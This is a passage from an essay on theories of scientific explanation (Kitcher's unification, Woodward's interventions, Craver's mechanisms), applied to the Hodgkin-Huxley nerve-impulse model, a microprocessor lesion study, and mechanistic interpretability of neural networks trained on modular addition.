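Kitcher introduced his own theory in 1981 and developed it further in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). He counts patterns of argument instead of laws, and argues that scientists understand the world better when they can derive many facts by using the same few patterns repeatedly. A derivation is explanatory only if it belongs to what he calls the explanatory store, the set of derivations that best unifies everything scientists believe at the time.

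A pattern has three parts. The first is a list of schematic sentences, in which dummy letters replace some of the words. The second is a set of filling instructions for replacing the letters, and the third is a classification, which identifies the premises and shows how the other lines follow. One of Kitcher's examples is the pattern that geneticists used around 1900, after the rediscovery of Mendel's work. Its schematic sentences are roughly these:

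1. A gene has two forms (alleles), A and a, and A is dominant.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and those with aa have trait P′.
3. In the family tree, individual i₁ has the pair of alleles G₁, i₂ has G₂, and so on, which agrees with the traits that people have observed.
4. Each of an individual's two alleles has a probability of ½ of going to any one of its offspring.
5. The expected mix of allele pairs among the offspring of each cross is D.
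6. The expected mix of traits among the offspring of each cross is E.

The filling instructions are to replace A and a with the names of alleles, P and P′ with traits, the i's with individuals and the G's with pairs of alleles. D and E stand for lists of proportions. According to the classification, lines 1 to 4 are premises, line 5 follows from 3 and 4 by the rules of probability, and line 6 follows from 5 and 2.

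For example, suppose we cross two pea plants that each have one allele for purple flowers, which is dominant, and one for white. The pattern gives a quarter AA, a half Aa and a quarter aa, so we should expect three purple-flowered plants for every white one. If the letters stand for round and wrinkled seeds instead, the same steps give three round to one wrinkled.

Later geneticists widened the pattern to cover several genes, then genes that tend to be inherited together because they are on the same chromosome. Molecular biologists added steps that derive line 2 from DNA sequences and the proteins that cells make from them, although only a few cases, such as sickle-cell anaemia, come close to a complete derivation. Even the probability of ½ in line 4 became a blank to fill in case by case, because some genes have a different probability of being passed on. By then, hardly any general laws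 about the inheritance of genes were left for Friedman to count. The field was still highly unified, which Kitcher's theory can explain.

Kitcher's account also explains why some students can recite Newton's laws but cannot do the exercises at the end of the chapter. They know the statements but have not learned the patterns. Like Kitcher, de Regt judges whether people understand a theory by what they can do with it.

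A set of patterns unifies better if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, meaning that they put tighter limits on what can fill the blanks and how the steps must go. Without stringency, the best theory of everything would be "Fate decreed it, and whatever fate decrees happens", because that single pattern can yield any fact. Kitcher also requires consistency, so anyone who uses a pattern to explain the orbit of Mars must accept the same pattern for Venus if the premises are true.

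Kitcher gives no formula for weighing the three factors against each other. He hopes that in real cases one set of patterns will do at least as well as its rivals on all three, but he admits he does not know whether it will.

### Which way explanations run

The theory has to show why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the other way round. Kitcher wants to do this without assuming anything about causes, because he thinks our beliefs about causes come from our search for unified explanations.

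His answer is that scientists already have a pattern for explaining the sizes of things such as towers, mountains, stars and animals. They describe how the object began and what has changed it since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us one more pattern and no new conclusions. We would lose conclusions if we used the shadow pattern instead, since an object in the dark has no shadow.

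An opponent could reply that an object in the dark would still cast a shadow of a certain length if someone lit it. Kitcher points out that to derive the size of an embryo's gut from a shadow, we would have to imagine unrolling the lining and shining a light on it, and for a DNA molecule we would have to imagine coating it and firing radiation at it. "The shadow pattern" would then be a name for several different patterns. Kitcher rules out such groupings by requiring patterns to use only projectable predicates, which are those we are willing to extend from observed cases to new ones.

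This handles the case of shadows, but Barnes argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* that the theory cannot in principle give explanation a direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of the solar system. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so an astronomer can derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both kinds of derivation use the same laws and the same kinds of premise, and there are equally many of each. But most of us think that only the derivation from earlier to later explains anything.

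Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, uses this to reply directly to Kitcher. Gijsbers proposes replacing the pattern that starts from an object's origin with one that starts from its final state and works backwards through the changes. If we know enough, the backward pattern gives all the same conclusions except the final states, and it makes up for these by giving the initial states.

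For planets, the best response is probably to accept the result and hold that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation. For towers, the backward pattern has far fewer usable instances in practice. Working out a demolished tower's height from its final state might require the position of every scrap of rubble and the motion of a great deal of air, whereas the architect's plans give the height in one line. *Asymmetry in the unificationist theory of causal explanation* (Sansom and Shields, 2018) also defends unification against some of these criticisms. But the reply about towers relies on how things happen to go in our world, and accepting the result for planets means giving up some of the ordinary causal judgements that Kitcher hoped to recover. It would be simpler to admit that unification needs some help from causes.

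### Unity without explanation, and explanation without unity

As Gijsbers recounts, Kitcher noticed in 1981 that his theory seemed to make it trivially easy for explanations to look unified. We can list the conclusions of any pattern Kitcher approves of, then replace that pattern with "α, therefore α", where α can be filled in only with sentences from the list. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is at least as stringent as the old one. If we do this for every pattern in the explanatory store, we have as many patterns as before, but each fact is explained by itself.

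To prevent this, Kitcher banned any pattern that could yield every sentence if we relaxed its filling instructions. Gijsbers avoids the ban with the pattern "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", which can yield only claims that something is bigger than the moon.

We can avoid this problem by counting premises as well as patterns. On a rival theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, a derivation unifies our beliefs only if it reduces what we have to assume, even after we count any new hypotheses it introduces. Deriving a fact from itself therefore never counts as unification. Gijsbers agrees that this solves the problem, and it brings the theory back towards Friedman's original idea.

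It does not help with another of Gijsbers's examples. A tornado has destroyed a town, and the only surviving record is a list of the inhabitants, their clubs and whether each was bald. The list shows that every member of the local Rotary was bald. If the club was large enough, we can derive many other facts from this one, so it unifies our knowledge of the town on either theory, even though nobody was bald because they belonged to the Rotary.

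Kitcher's best reply is that "member of the Rotary" is not projectable here, since nobody would expect the next person who joins to be bald. That seems right, but it requires us to judge which regularities are accidental before we assess unification, which was supposed to supply that judgement. Gijsbers is therefore right that unification is not sufficient for explanation.

The case that unification is unnecessary for explanation is weaker. Gijsbers's main scientific example is Max Planck's explanation of the light that hot objects give off. Planck assumed that light energy comes in separate packets, which fitted the measurements but broke many connections that physicists had made by treating light as a wave. Gijsbers thinks it was a perfectly good explanation for anyone willing to believe the premise. On this view, we prefer unifying explanations only because they are easier to believe.

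Kitcher answers this well by distinguishing explanations that are acceptable at a given time from correct ones, which would remain in the explanatory store if science developed rationally without end. Planck's packets became part of quantum theory, which unified far more than the wave theory had, so his explanation could be correct even though it was disruptive in 1900. But nobody in 1900 could have used this standard to tell that it was correct.

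Roche and Sober give the example of a red rose and a red fire hydrant, which are red for unrelated reasons, so it would be a mistake to insist on a common explanation. They grant that unification might still be the key to explaining laws, which is all Friedman claimed. He thought explanations of particular events were rare in the physical sciences.

Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*, attacks the link between unification and understanding. As Mulnix (2011) describes the dispute in a paper of the same title, many philosophers have assumed that the premises of an explanation are intelligible and make the conclusion intelligible too. Friedman denies this because the premises are ultimately mysterious as well. Barnes calls the resulting view "derivational skepticism", which holds that deriving a fact from something else is never enough by itself to make it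 less mysterious. Barnes argues that this account of understanding is false and that the whole unification theory is therefore misconceived.

Everyday cases seem to support Barnes. If we learn that a gas leak caused an explosion next door, we understand the explosion better, even though we now accept one more fact than before. A defender of Friedman can reply that we already knew how leaking gas causes explosions and have now fitted one more event into that pattern. This is a good reply when the pattern is already known, but it is less convincing when somebody discovers a new kind of cause with only one known effect. Such a discovery surely gives us some understanding, even if a cause with many known effects would give us more.

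Roche and Sober report James Woodward's objection that Kitcher's theory makes explanation "winner-takes-all". Only derivations in the most unifying set count as explanations, so if one theory explains a fact, no other theory can also explain it. General relativity covers everything that Newton's theory of gravity does and more, so it seems that Newton's theory does not explain the tides, which is hard to believe.

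Friedman's definition does not have this problem. Suppose one law explains B and G, and a deeper law explains the first law and several others. Both laws can reduce the number of facts we have to accept, so both can explain B. Kitcher can say something similar when an old pattern survives inside a new one, as the pattern from 1900 does in molecular genetics. This reply is less helpful for Newton's theory, which conflicts with Einstein's. Kitcher acknowledges that scientists still use Newtonian mechanics to explain trajectories, and treats his requirement that they believe all the premises as an idealisation.

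A simpler solution is to use unification to measure how good an explanation is, without requiring it of every explanation. On this view, Newton's theory explains the tides well, and Einstein's theory explains them along with a wider range of phenomena. Erasmus and Brunet took a similar view of the mammogram network.

### What the theory asks of network science

Under the unification standard, an explanation of neural networks should use a few patterns of argument to cover many networks, tasks or behaviours. Even a pattern that only describes the network's arithmetic can meet this standard: "Network N has weights W; its input is x; multiplying, adding and applying ReLU as W requires gives y; so the output is y." This one pattern covers every output of every network of this kind, from the ten-number network to one with billions of weights, so it does extremely well on Kitcher's count of patterns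 and conclusions.

This gives some support to Erasmus and colleagues, who wanted to explain the mammogram network in just this way. But the pattern does badly on Friedman's measure, which counts what we have to take as given, because each new network brings a new list of weights. It also yields only single outputs, never a regular behaviour.

A more useful pattern for the ten-number network would go like this:

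1. The hidden units of network N come in pairs, with weights w and −w on the input and the same bias.
2. The next layer gives both units in a pair the same weight.
3. Changing x to −x therefore only swaps the two activations in each pair.
4. So N gives the same output for x and −x.

This explains a regular behaviour from two premises, and it applies to any network with such pairs, whatever its other weights or its use. It does not cover the untidy version of the network, which has first-layer weights of 2 and −0.5 but gives the same outputs. We can include that version by comparing the products of the weights along each route through the network, since 2 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 are both 1. This wider pattern covers more networks and shows that the behaviour does not depend on the tidy weights.

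Two easy mistakes can make a pattern look wider than it is. The first is to join several unrelated explanations with "or" and give them a single name, as with the shadow pattern for embryos and DNA. The second is to pick a feature that happens to accompany a behaviour in every network examined so far, as with membership of the Rotary. Examining many networks does not prevent the second mistake, because networks trained on similar data may share many features that make no difference to what they do.

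There may also be few good patterns to find. The philosopher David Lewis raised this worry about Kitcher's theory in general, asking what happens if the world is not unified. Kitcher answered that science might end up with many patterns or few, but that no causes exist beyond those that would appear in the most unified account at the end of inquiry. This is hard to believe about a neural network. Even if training has left it with a jumble of unrelated tricks, an engineer can delete one unit and see the output change, whether or not that unit ever fits into a general theory.

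## The nerve impulse and the microprocessor: explanation by mechanism

Supporters of the mechanism standard start from facts like the one about the deleted unit. A favourite example is the nerve impulse, because physiologists had excellent equations for it long before they knew what the equations described.

A nerve cell at rest is about 70 millivolts more negative on the inside than on the outside. If something stimulates it enough, the voltage inside rises quickly past zero, falls briefly below its resting level and then recovers. This impulse, or action potential, travels down the axon, the long fibre that carries the cell's signals.

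In the summer of 1949 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the currents behind the nerve impulse in the giant axon of the squid. They used a voltage clamp, which changes the voltage across the membrane suddenly and then holds it fixed. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes how Hodgkin and Huxley told the currents apart. After a jump in voltage, current flowed into the axon and then out of it. When they replaced the sodium outside with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, the inward current vanished. So sodium had carried the inward current, and potassium presumably carried the outward current that remained.

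For a patch of membrane with the same voltage V throughout, the equations that they published in 1952 come down to this:

C × (rate of change of V) = −(sodium current + potassium current + a small leak)

current of an ion = g × (V − E)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The conductance g measures how easily the ion crosses, and E is the voltage at which the ion has no net tendency to cross. The difficult part was g, which changes with voltage and time. After a rise in voltage, the potassium conductance barely changes at first and then increases, but when the voltage drops back, the conductance falls immediately and much faster than it rose.

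As *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* recounts, Hodgkin and Huxley accounted for this with charged particles in the membrane. Potassium can cross only where four particles have all moved into position, and the departure of any one of them stops it. If each is in position with probability n, then

g for potassium = maximum × n⁴

When n has risen to 0.1, n⁴ is only 0.0001, so the conductance rises slowly at first. If n decays as e^(−t/τ), n⁴ decays as e^(−4t/τ), four times as fast. Sodium can pass only when three particles are in position, each with probability m, and a fourth particle is not blocking the path. If h is the probability that the path is clear, the sodium conductance is its maximum × m³ × h.

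The impulse follows from these rules. A small rise in voltage quickly raises m, so sodium enters and the voltage rises further, which raises m again. Meanwhile h falls and n rises, but more slowly. Sodium stops entering, potassium leaves, and the voltage drops. Because n takes time to fall, potassium keeps leaving and the voltage dips below its resting level. The equations correctly predicted the shape of the impulse and the threshold for firing, even though Hodgkin and Huxley had built them from measurements at fixed voltages.

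Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what the particles were, or what the ions passed through. They never mentioned ion channels in their papers, and did not rule out that sodium crossed the membrane attached to a fat-soluble carrier. Evidence for channels came over the next two decades. Tetrodotoxin, a poison from certain marine fish, blocked the sodium current but not the potassium current, which suggested separate routes. Clay Armstrong put a molecule with a long tail inside the axon and found that the potassium current started normally and then died away. It was as if the molecule had drifted into an open pore and plugged it, which would not happen with a carrier. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed the channels by measuring the current through a single one, and in 1998 Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel.

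### Whether the equations explained anything

The philosopher Carl Craver thinks that the equations alone did not explain the impulse, as Hodgkin and Huxley themselves insisted. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver admits that the equations look like an ideal case for anyone who thinks explanation is deduction from laws, because the impulse follows from laws of physics and chemistry combined with particular conditions. But the equations state how the conductances change, not what makes them change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports, Craver calls the model a "mechanism sketch" because it leaves out the molecules. On this view, neuroscientists could explain the impulse only once they could describe the channels.

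Marcel Weber, whom Craver is answering, holds that the physical laws provide the explanation. Arnon Levy defends the equations differently. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* argues that the model leaves out the molecules on purpose, to explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. On such a reading, n⁴ is the fraction of potassium gates open at a given moment. A smooth current requires a great many gates, but it does not matter what they are made of.

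Craver and Levy seem to me to be right about different questions. The voltage shoots up and falls back because sodium enters and then potassium leaves, and the equations show how much of each moves and what would happen with less sodium outside. But the equations don't explain why the membrane lets sodium through when the voltage rises. Hodgkin and Huxley only fitted curves to their measurements of this, so Craver's complaint is fair here.

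Even so, the particles were more than a device for fitting curves. Hodgkin and Huxley saw that charged particles moving in the membrane should produce a small current. They looked for it, didn't find it, and concluded that it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the ionic currents. About twenty years later, other researchers recorded it at about 2% of the peak sodium current.

### Marks, activities and interventions

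A theory of mechanism needs a way to tell real causes from things that merely go along with them. Salmon's answer was that a causal process can carry a mark. If someone puts red glass in front of a lighthouse lamp, the beam is red from there on. If they hold the glass against a wall that the beam sweeps across, the moving spot turns red only at that place. So the beam is a causal process and the spot is not. Salmon thought we explain an event by tracing the causal processes that led to it, or the ones inside it that make it what it is.

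Christopher Hitchcock showed that marks can establish that two events are connected without identifying which features of the connection matter. When a billiard player chalks the cue and strikes a ball, the ball transmits both momentum and a smudge of blue chalk, but only the momentum explains where the ball goes.

Salmon's examples were mostly from physics, and Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver found it unclear how to apply his ideas to biology. In 2000 they proposed that a mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things like ions, channels and membranes, and activities are what they do, such as attracting, pushing, binding and opening. For example, a nerve cell begins to pass on a signal when a chemical messenger binds to channels at its receiving end and they open,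 letting sodium in. This sets off an impulse that runs to the far end, where calcium enters and makes small packets of messenger fuse with the membrane and release their contents. This kind of explanation doesn't need a general law, which makes it useful in biology, where there are few such laws.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, finds a gap in this account. Suppose that the binding also makes the membrane tremble slightly, with no further effects. Someone could then say that the messenger binds, the membrane trembles, calcium enters and the cell releases its own messenger. This explanation has organised parts and a regular sequence, but it wrongly includes the trembling. Supporters of activities want to say that the trembling does not produce the calcium's entry. But some of them also deny that any general account can separate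 productive activities from the rest, so they can only say that competent scientists leave the trembling out.

James Woodward's 2003 theory does better. On his view, X causes Y if intervening to change X, without affecting Y by any other route, would change Y. If we could hold the membrane still while the messenger bound to it, the cell would release its own messenger anyway, so the trembling does not cause the release. This reasoning holds even if nobody has the equipment to carry out the intervention.

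The same test works for the barometer and the flagpole. Turning a barometer's needle by hand brings no storm. Sawing the top off a flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp does nothing to the pole. Kitcher had to work hard to derive this direction of explanation from patterns of argument. It follows directly from Woodward's account, but only because that account starts from causes. Hodgkin and Huxley's choline experiment is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and their equations give the effects of further changes to the sodium.

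Woodward's test does not require a mechanism, however. A good clinical trial can show that a drug causes recovery while leaving everyone in the dark about how. Craver therefore adds two conditions for deciding which parts belong to the mechanism for some behaviour, under the name of mutual manipulability:

- intervening on the part can change the behaviour of the whole;
- intervening to set off the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does.

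Sodium channels meet both conditions. Blocking them with tetrodotoxin stops the impulse, and triggering an impulse opens them. The hidden unit for positive inputs in the ten-number network does too. With an input of 3, setting the unit's activation to zero changes the answer from "far" to "near", and changing the input from 1 to 3 changes the activation from 1 to 3.

The constant logit of 2 for "near" is a harder case. Raising it to 4 would also turn the answer for 3 into "near", but no input ever changes it, so it fails the second condition. Yet it helps set the boundary between near and far, so an explanation that left it out would be incomplete. Craver can reply that he offered his conditions as sufficient for being a component, not as necessary. The theory then doesn't wrongly exclude the constant, but it doesn't determine whether the constant is a component either.

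### How much detail is enough

Franklin-Hall's main complaint is that Craver's conditions admit bad explanations. Suppose we divide a nerve cell into four equal chunks and explain its signal by saying that the messenger changes the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases its own messenger. This is a terrible explanation, even though every statement in it is true and the causes run in the right direction. Intervening on a chunk also changes the output, and exposing the cell to the messenger changes the chunk.

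Franklin-Hall finds no condition that would exclude the chunks. Several instruments can detect the chunks' properties, and the properties that matter to the signal are as stable as the signal itself. Franklin-Hall compares a rule that allows only the parts scientists already recognise to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

A mechanist could answer that channels let us predict far more than chunks do. Someone who knows only about the chunks can't predict what tetrodotoxin would do. That is a good reason to prefer channels, but by the same measure a description of every atom should be better still. Craver and William Bechtel resist this conclusion, and hold that a behaviour should usually be explained by the parts one level down. Franklin-Hall asks why we should stop there if going down one level makes an explanation better. Their advice also assumes that we can already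 tell good parts from chunks.

Michael Strevens's rule for how much detail to include is to start with a full physical account of how the event came about, then remove or weaken every premise that the event does not need. If a rock breaks a window, we can leave out the exact paths of the splinters, because the window would have broken anyway. If we want to know why it broke in just that pattern, we need many of those details. Strevens does not allow "a rock or a sonic boom" to count as a single cause, because the two are physically too different. Under this rule, the right amount of detail depends on what we are explaining, as it seemed to in the case of Hodgkin and Huxley.

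Other philosophers think that leaving things out can make an explanation better. Levy and Bechtel argue that a mechanism's pattern of connections often explains what it does, whatever the parts are. Suppose A switches on B, which takes time to build up, and C comes on only when A and B are both present. A brief burst of A will not switch on C, because A is gone by the time enough B has built up. This holds whether the parts are genes or relays, and listing the molecules in one bacterium would only make it harder to see.

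Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further. Physicists can get realistic fluid flow out of a toy model in which particles hop around a grid and bounce off each other by a few simple rules. No real fluid is built like that, but Batterman and Rice say the model still explains fluid flow, because we want to know why such different fluids flow alike, and the answer is that most of their details make no difference.

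Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that mechanists ask for all the relevant details, not every detail. This answers Levy and Bechtel well enough, because the pattern of connections is a causal fact about the mechanism, and we can test it by cutting a connection. The reply is less convincing against Batterman and Rice. Examining the parts of one fluid will show how that fluid flows, but to learn that its details do not matter, we have to compare it with other fluids, and this is closer to what Friedman and Kitcher wanted from an explanation.

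### A chip with a Donkey Kong transistor

Hodgkin and Huxley succeeded in explaining the nerve impulse, but they already knew a lot about it when they started. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of each one at every moment.

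An electrical engineering student can explain how this chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two small stores called registers, an arithmetic circuit adds them. That circuit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

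Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only had to start each game. They then damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
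| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| Only one game fails | 186 |
| All three games start | 1,565 |

(The published figures add up to one more transistor than the chip has.) No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who found the 186 might claim to have discovered "Donkey Kong transistors". Each of the 186 helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding, that only one game happens to need before its first frame.

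Other methods did little better. Neuroscientists often look for cells whose activity rises and falls with some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five they show have no direct connection with brightness. They also used a statistical method that infers influence when the past activity of one region helps predict another's. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

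A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs passes Woodward's test, since forcing it on stops the game from starting. If it also switches while the game loads, it meets both of Craver's conditions. Both tests are right that the transistor is part of the mechanism that starts Donkey Kong. The mistake is to infer that its job is to run the game because the game fails without it. An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does, and more interventions of the same kind would only identify more parts that matter.

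These were arguably poor interventions, because forcing a transistor on is crude and whether a frame appears describes very little of what a computer does. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say they would have learned much more from the damage if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or had known that it contained adders and looked for them. Unlimited data and complete access were not enough without some idea of what to look for. *The crucial decade* quotes Hodgkin making the same point about the squid. He thought he and Huxley had finished so quickly, in about a month, because they had spent so long calculating what kind of system could produce an impulse, and "knew what we had to measure".

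### Networks as organisms

Researchers who study neural networks have the same complete access that Jonas and Kording had, and several philosophers have argued that they should use it as biologists would. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each tool answers one question, such as which pixels mattered in a photograph, for one audience. They recommend a coordinated search for how the whole network is organised, in which researchers break a behaviour into sub-tasks, find the parts that carry out each one, test these findings by intervening on the parts, and then rebuild what they think they have found. This takes a lot of resources, and Kästner and Crook accept that it may be worth doing only when the stakes are high.

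They also answer the worry that biologists still do not understand the brain. They point out that we know every weight in a network and can perform any experiment we like on it. This seems too hopeful, since Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the chip and their methods still did not explain it. Rebuilding a network by hand is a better reason for optimism. In the example that Kästner and Crook describe, researchers set the weights of a small curve-detecting network themselves and found that it responded much as the trained one did. They could not have done this from a list of which units matter. The result does not prove that the trained network works in the same way, since two designs can give the same responses, but it does rule out an empty success like finding the Donkey Kong transistors.

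Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends much the same steps, but worries more about whether a network is a mechanism at all. A network's units are usually numbers in a table, which a processor multiplies along with everything else, rather than physical objects, and an account of them leaves out the hardware. On Craver's strict standard, such an account is incomplete. Rabiza accepts this and calls the account a mechanism sketch, but treats the omission as harmless because different machines can carry out the same computation. The exceptions are cases where the hardware affects the result, for example by being too slow for a driverless car.

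So Rabiza uses Craver's term for what was wrong with Hodgkin and Huxley's model to describe a respectable kind of explanation. I think Rabiza is right about networks. Moving a network to another computer leaves its answers more or less the same, while changing its weights can change them completely, so by Woodward's test we should look at the weights. Rabiza also wants detailed accounts for developers and simpler ones for users, and concedes that even a correct mechanism may involve patterns for which people have no concepts.

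Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption of many interpretability researchers that a network has one true set of parts. They think that different divisions suit different purposes, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception, and that we should judge a division by how well it helps us understand causes, predict and intervene. This gives a partial answer to Franklin-Hall, which is that there is no general rule about the right parts because there is no general purpose. Dividing a nerve cell into chunks is useless for designing a drug, but it might help a surgeon locate damage along an axon.

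Williams and colleagues also warn that researchers eager to study a system's internals may neglect its behaviour. Odd mistakes and unusual cases can show which procedure the system is following before anyone examines its internals. Jonas and Kording had almost no such evidence, because after each lesion they recorded only whether a frame appeared.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles for getting from experiments to claims about mechanisms:

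1. Treat the choice of what to study, whether single units, circuits or the activity of many units together, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that someone can read off a network's activations from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Having found what the parts do, find out how they depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and across networks, and revise the original choice of what to study if necessary.

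They add that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

The chip example supports the third principle, and Hu and colleagues give another from living animals. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird stops singing properly. If they destroy the region permanently, the bird's singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions further along, which made the silenced region look more essential than it was. In neural networks, deleting a component can make it look less important than it is, because later components sometimes make up for part of the loss.

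To illustrate the fourth principle, they describe an experiment on mice that were waiting to make a movement. Silencing a planning area on one side of the brain disturbed the activity there, but the activity recovered soon after the silencing ended. When the experimenters silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side can evidently restore the other, which nobody could have learned by silencing one side at a time.

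These examples come from separate studies, so they support the principles individually but do not show that following all five would lead to a better account of any particular network. Hu and colleagues and Williams and colleagues also differ in outlook. Evidence should be able to count against a choice of parts if that choice is a hypothesis, but evidence alone cannot settle the choice if it depends on our purposes.

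The two versions of the ten-number network suggest that both are partly right. When the input is −3, the hidden unit for negative inputs has an activation of 3 in the tidy version and 1.5 in the untidy one, where a larger weight in the next layer makes up the difference. So the unit itself computes the distance from zero only in the tidy version, but the route through it contributes that distance in both. Experiments can establish that much. But an engineer who plans to replace the unit's activation with another number needs to know which version they have, because an activation of 1 adds 1 to the logit for "far" in the tidy version and 2 in the untidy one.

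## Networks that do clock arithmetic: several mechanisms and a proposed common one

The ten-number network is small enough to understand by looking at it. To test whether anyone could explain a trained network with many thousands of weights, researchers wanted a task with known answers and few enough inputs to try them all. Many chose modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), where 12 is the modulus.

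This is harder for a network than it sounds, because each number arrives as a separate symbol and nothing in the input shows that 7 comes between 6 and 8. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on tasks like this soon get every training example right but fail on most others, then start getting the others right long afterwards, which they called grokking. A network that solves sums it has never seen can't be relying on stored answers, so it must contain some general procedure.

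### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out such a procedure for the modulus 113. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind large language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It has roughly 226,000 weights. The network replaces each number with a list of 128 learned values, called its embedding. A step called attention then mixes the lists for the two numbers, in proportions that depend on the inputs. A layer of 512 ReLU units processes the mixture, and the final weights produce 113 logits, one for each possible answer.

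Their explanation has three steps:

1. The embedding places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πfa/113. The frequency f is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network uses several frequencies at once, each with its own circle.
2. Attention and the ReLU units turn the positions of a and b into the position of a + b, using rules such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
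3. At each frequency, the final weights give every possible answer k a score of cos(2πf(a + b − k)/113). The network adds up the scores, and the highest total wins.

Researchers now call this procedure the Clock. We can do 8 + 6 (mod 12) by hand with it. The score of answer k at frequency f is cos(2πf(k − 14)/12), which gives:

| Answer k | Score at f = 1 | Score at f = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
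| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With f = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, so a little noise in the weights could change the result. At f = 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart, which puts 1 and 3 almost opposite the right answer, 2. With both frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 0 and 4, which score 1 lower than 2. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied combines five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

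The researchers tested the explanation by intervening on the network. They broke the logits down into waves of different frequencies and deleted some. Deleting any one of the five frequencies in the explanation raised the loss a lot, while deleting everything else cut it by 70%. According to the explanation, the final weights should also use only ten patterns in the ReLU units' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping just those ten halved the loss, and removing just those ten made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Finally, the researchers replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%.

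This is much better evidence than Jonas and Kording got by damaging transistors, because it tests what the parts compute as well as whether they matter. Step 2 has the least support, because a ReLU unit cannot multiply, and the formulas describe the units' outputs without showing how the units compute them.

The five frequencies also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had memorised its examples by about the 1,400th pass through the data. For the next 8,000 passes, its loss on unseen sums stayed flat while the waves grew steadily stronger. Then weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight at each step, removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen sums suddenly improved. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed that training eventually favours the general procedure over memorisation because the general procedure needs smaller weights. *Understanding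 AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts how they used this explanation to predict new effects, which they then confirmed, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising if training continues on too few examples.

### Averaging points

The Clock also does well by the familiarity standard. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduce it with a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 and ends at 1. But when they trained similar networks with a modulus of 59, some networks used a different algorithm.

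The other procedure, which they call the Pizza, takes the midpoint of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so the midpoint is at 210°, a little inside the circle. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, where the 2 is. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is at 30°, in exactly the opposite direction from 210°. Doubling 30° gives 60° as well. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the disc, which is how the Pizza got its name. The score of an answer k is

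|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a + b − k)/n)

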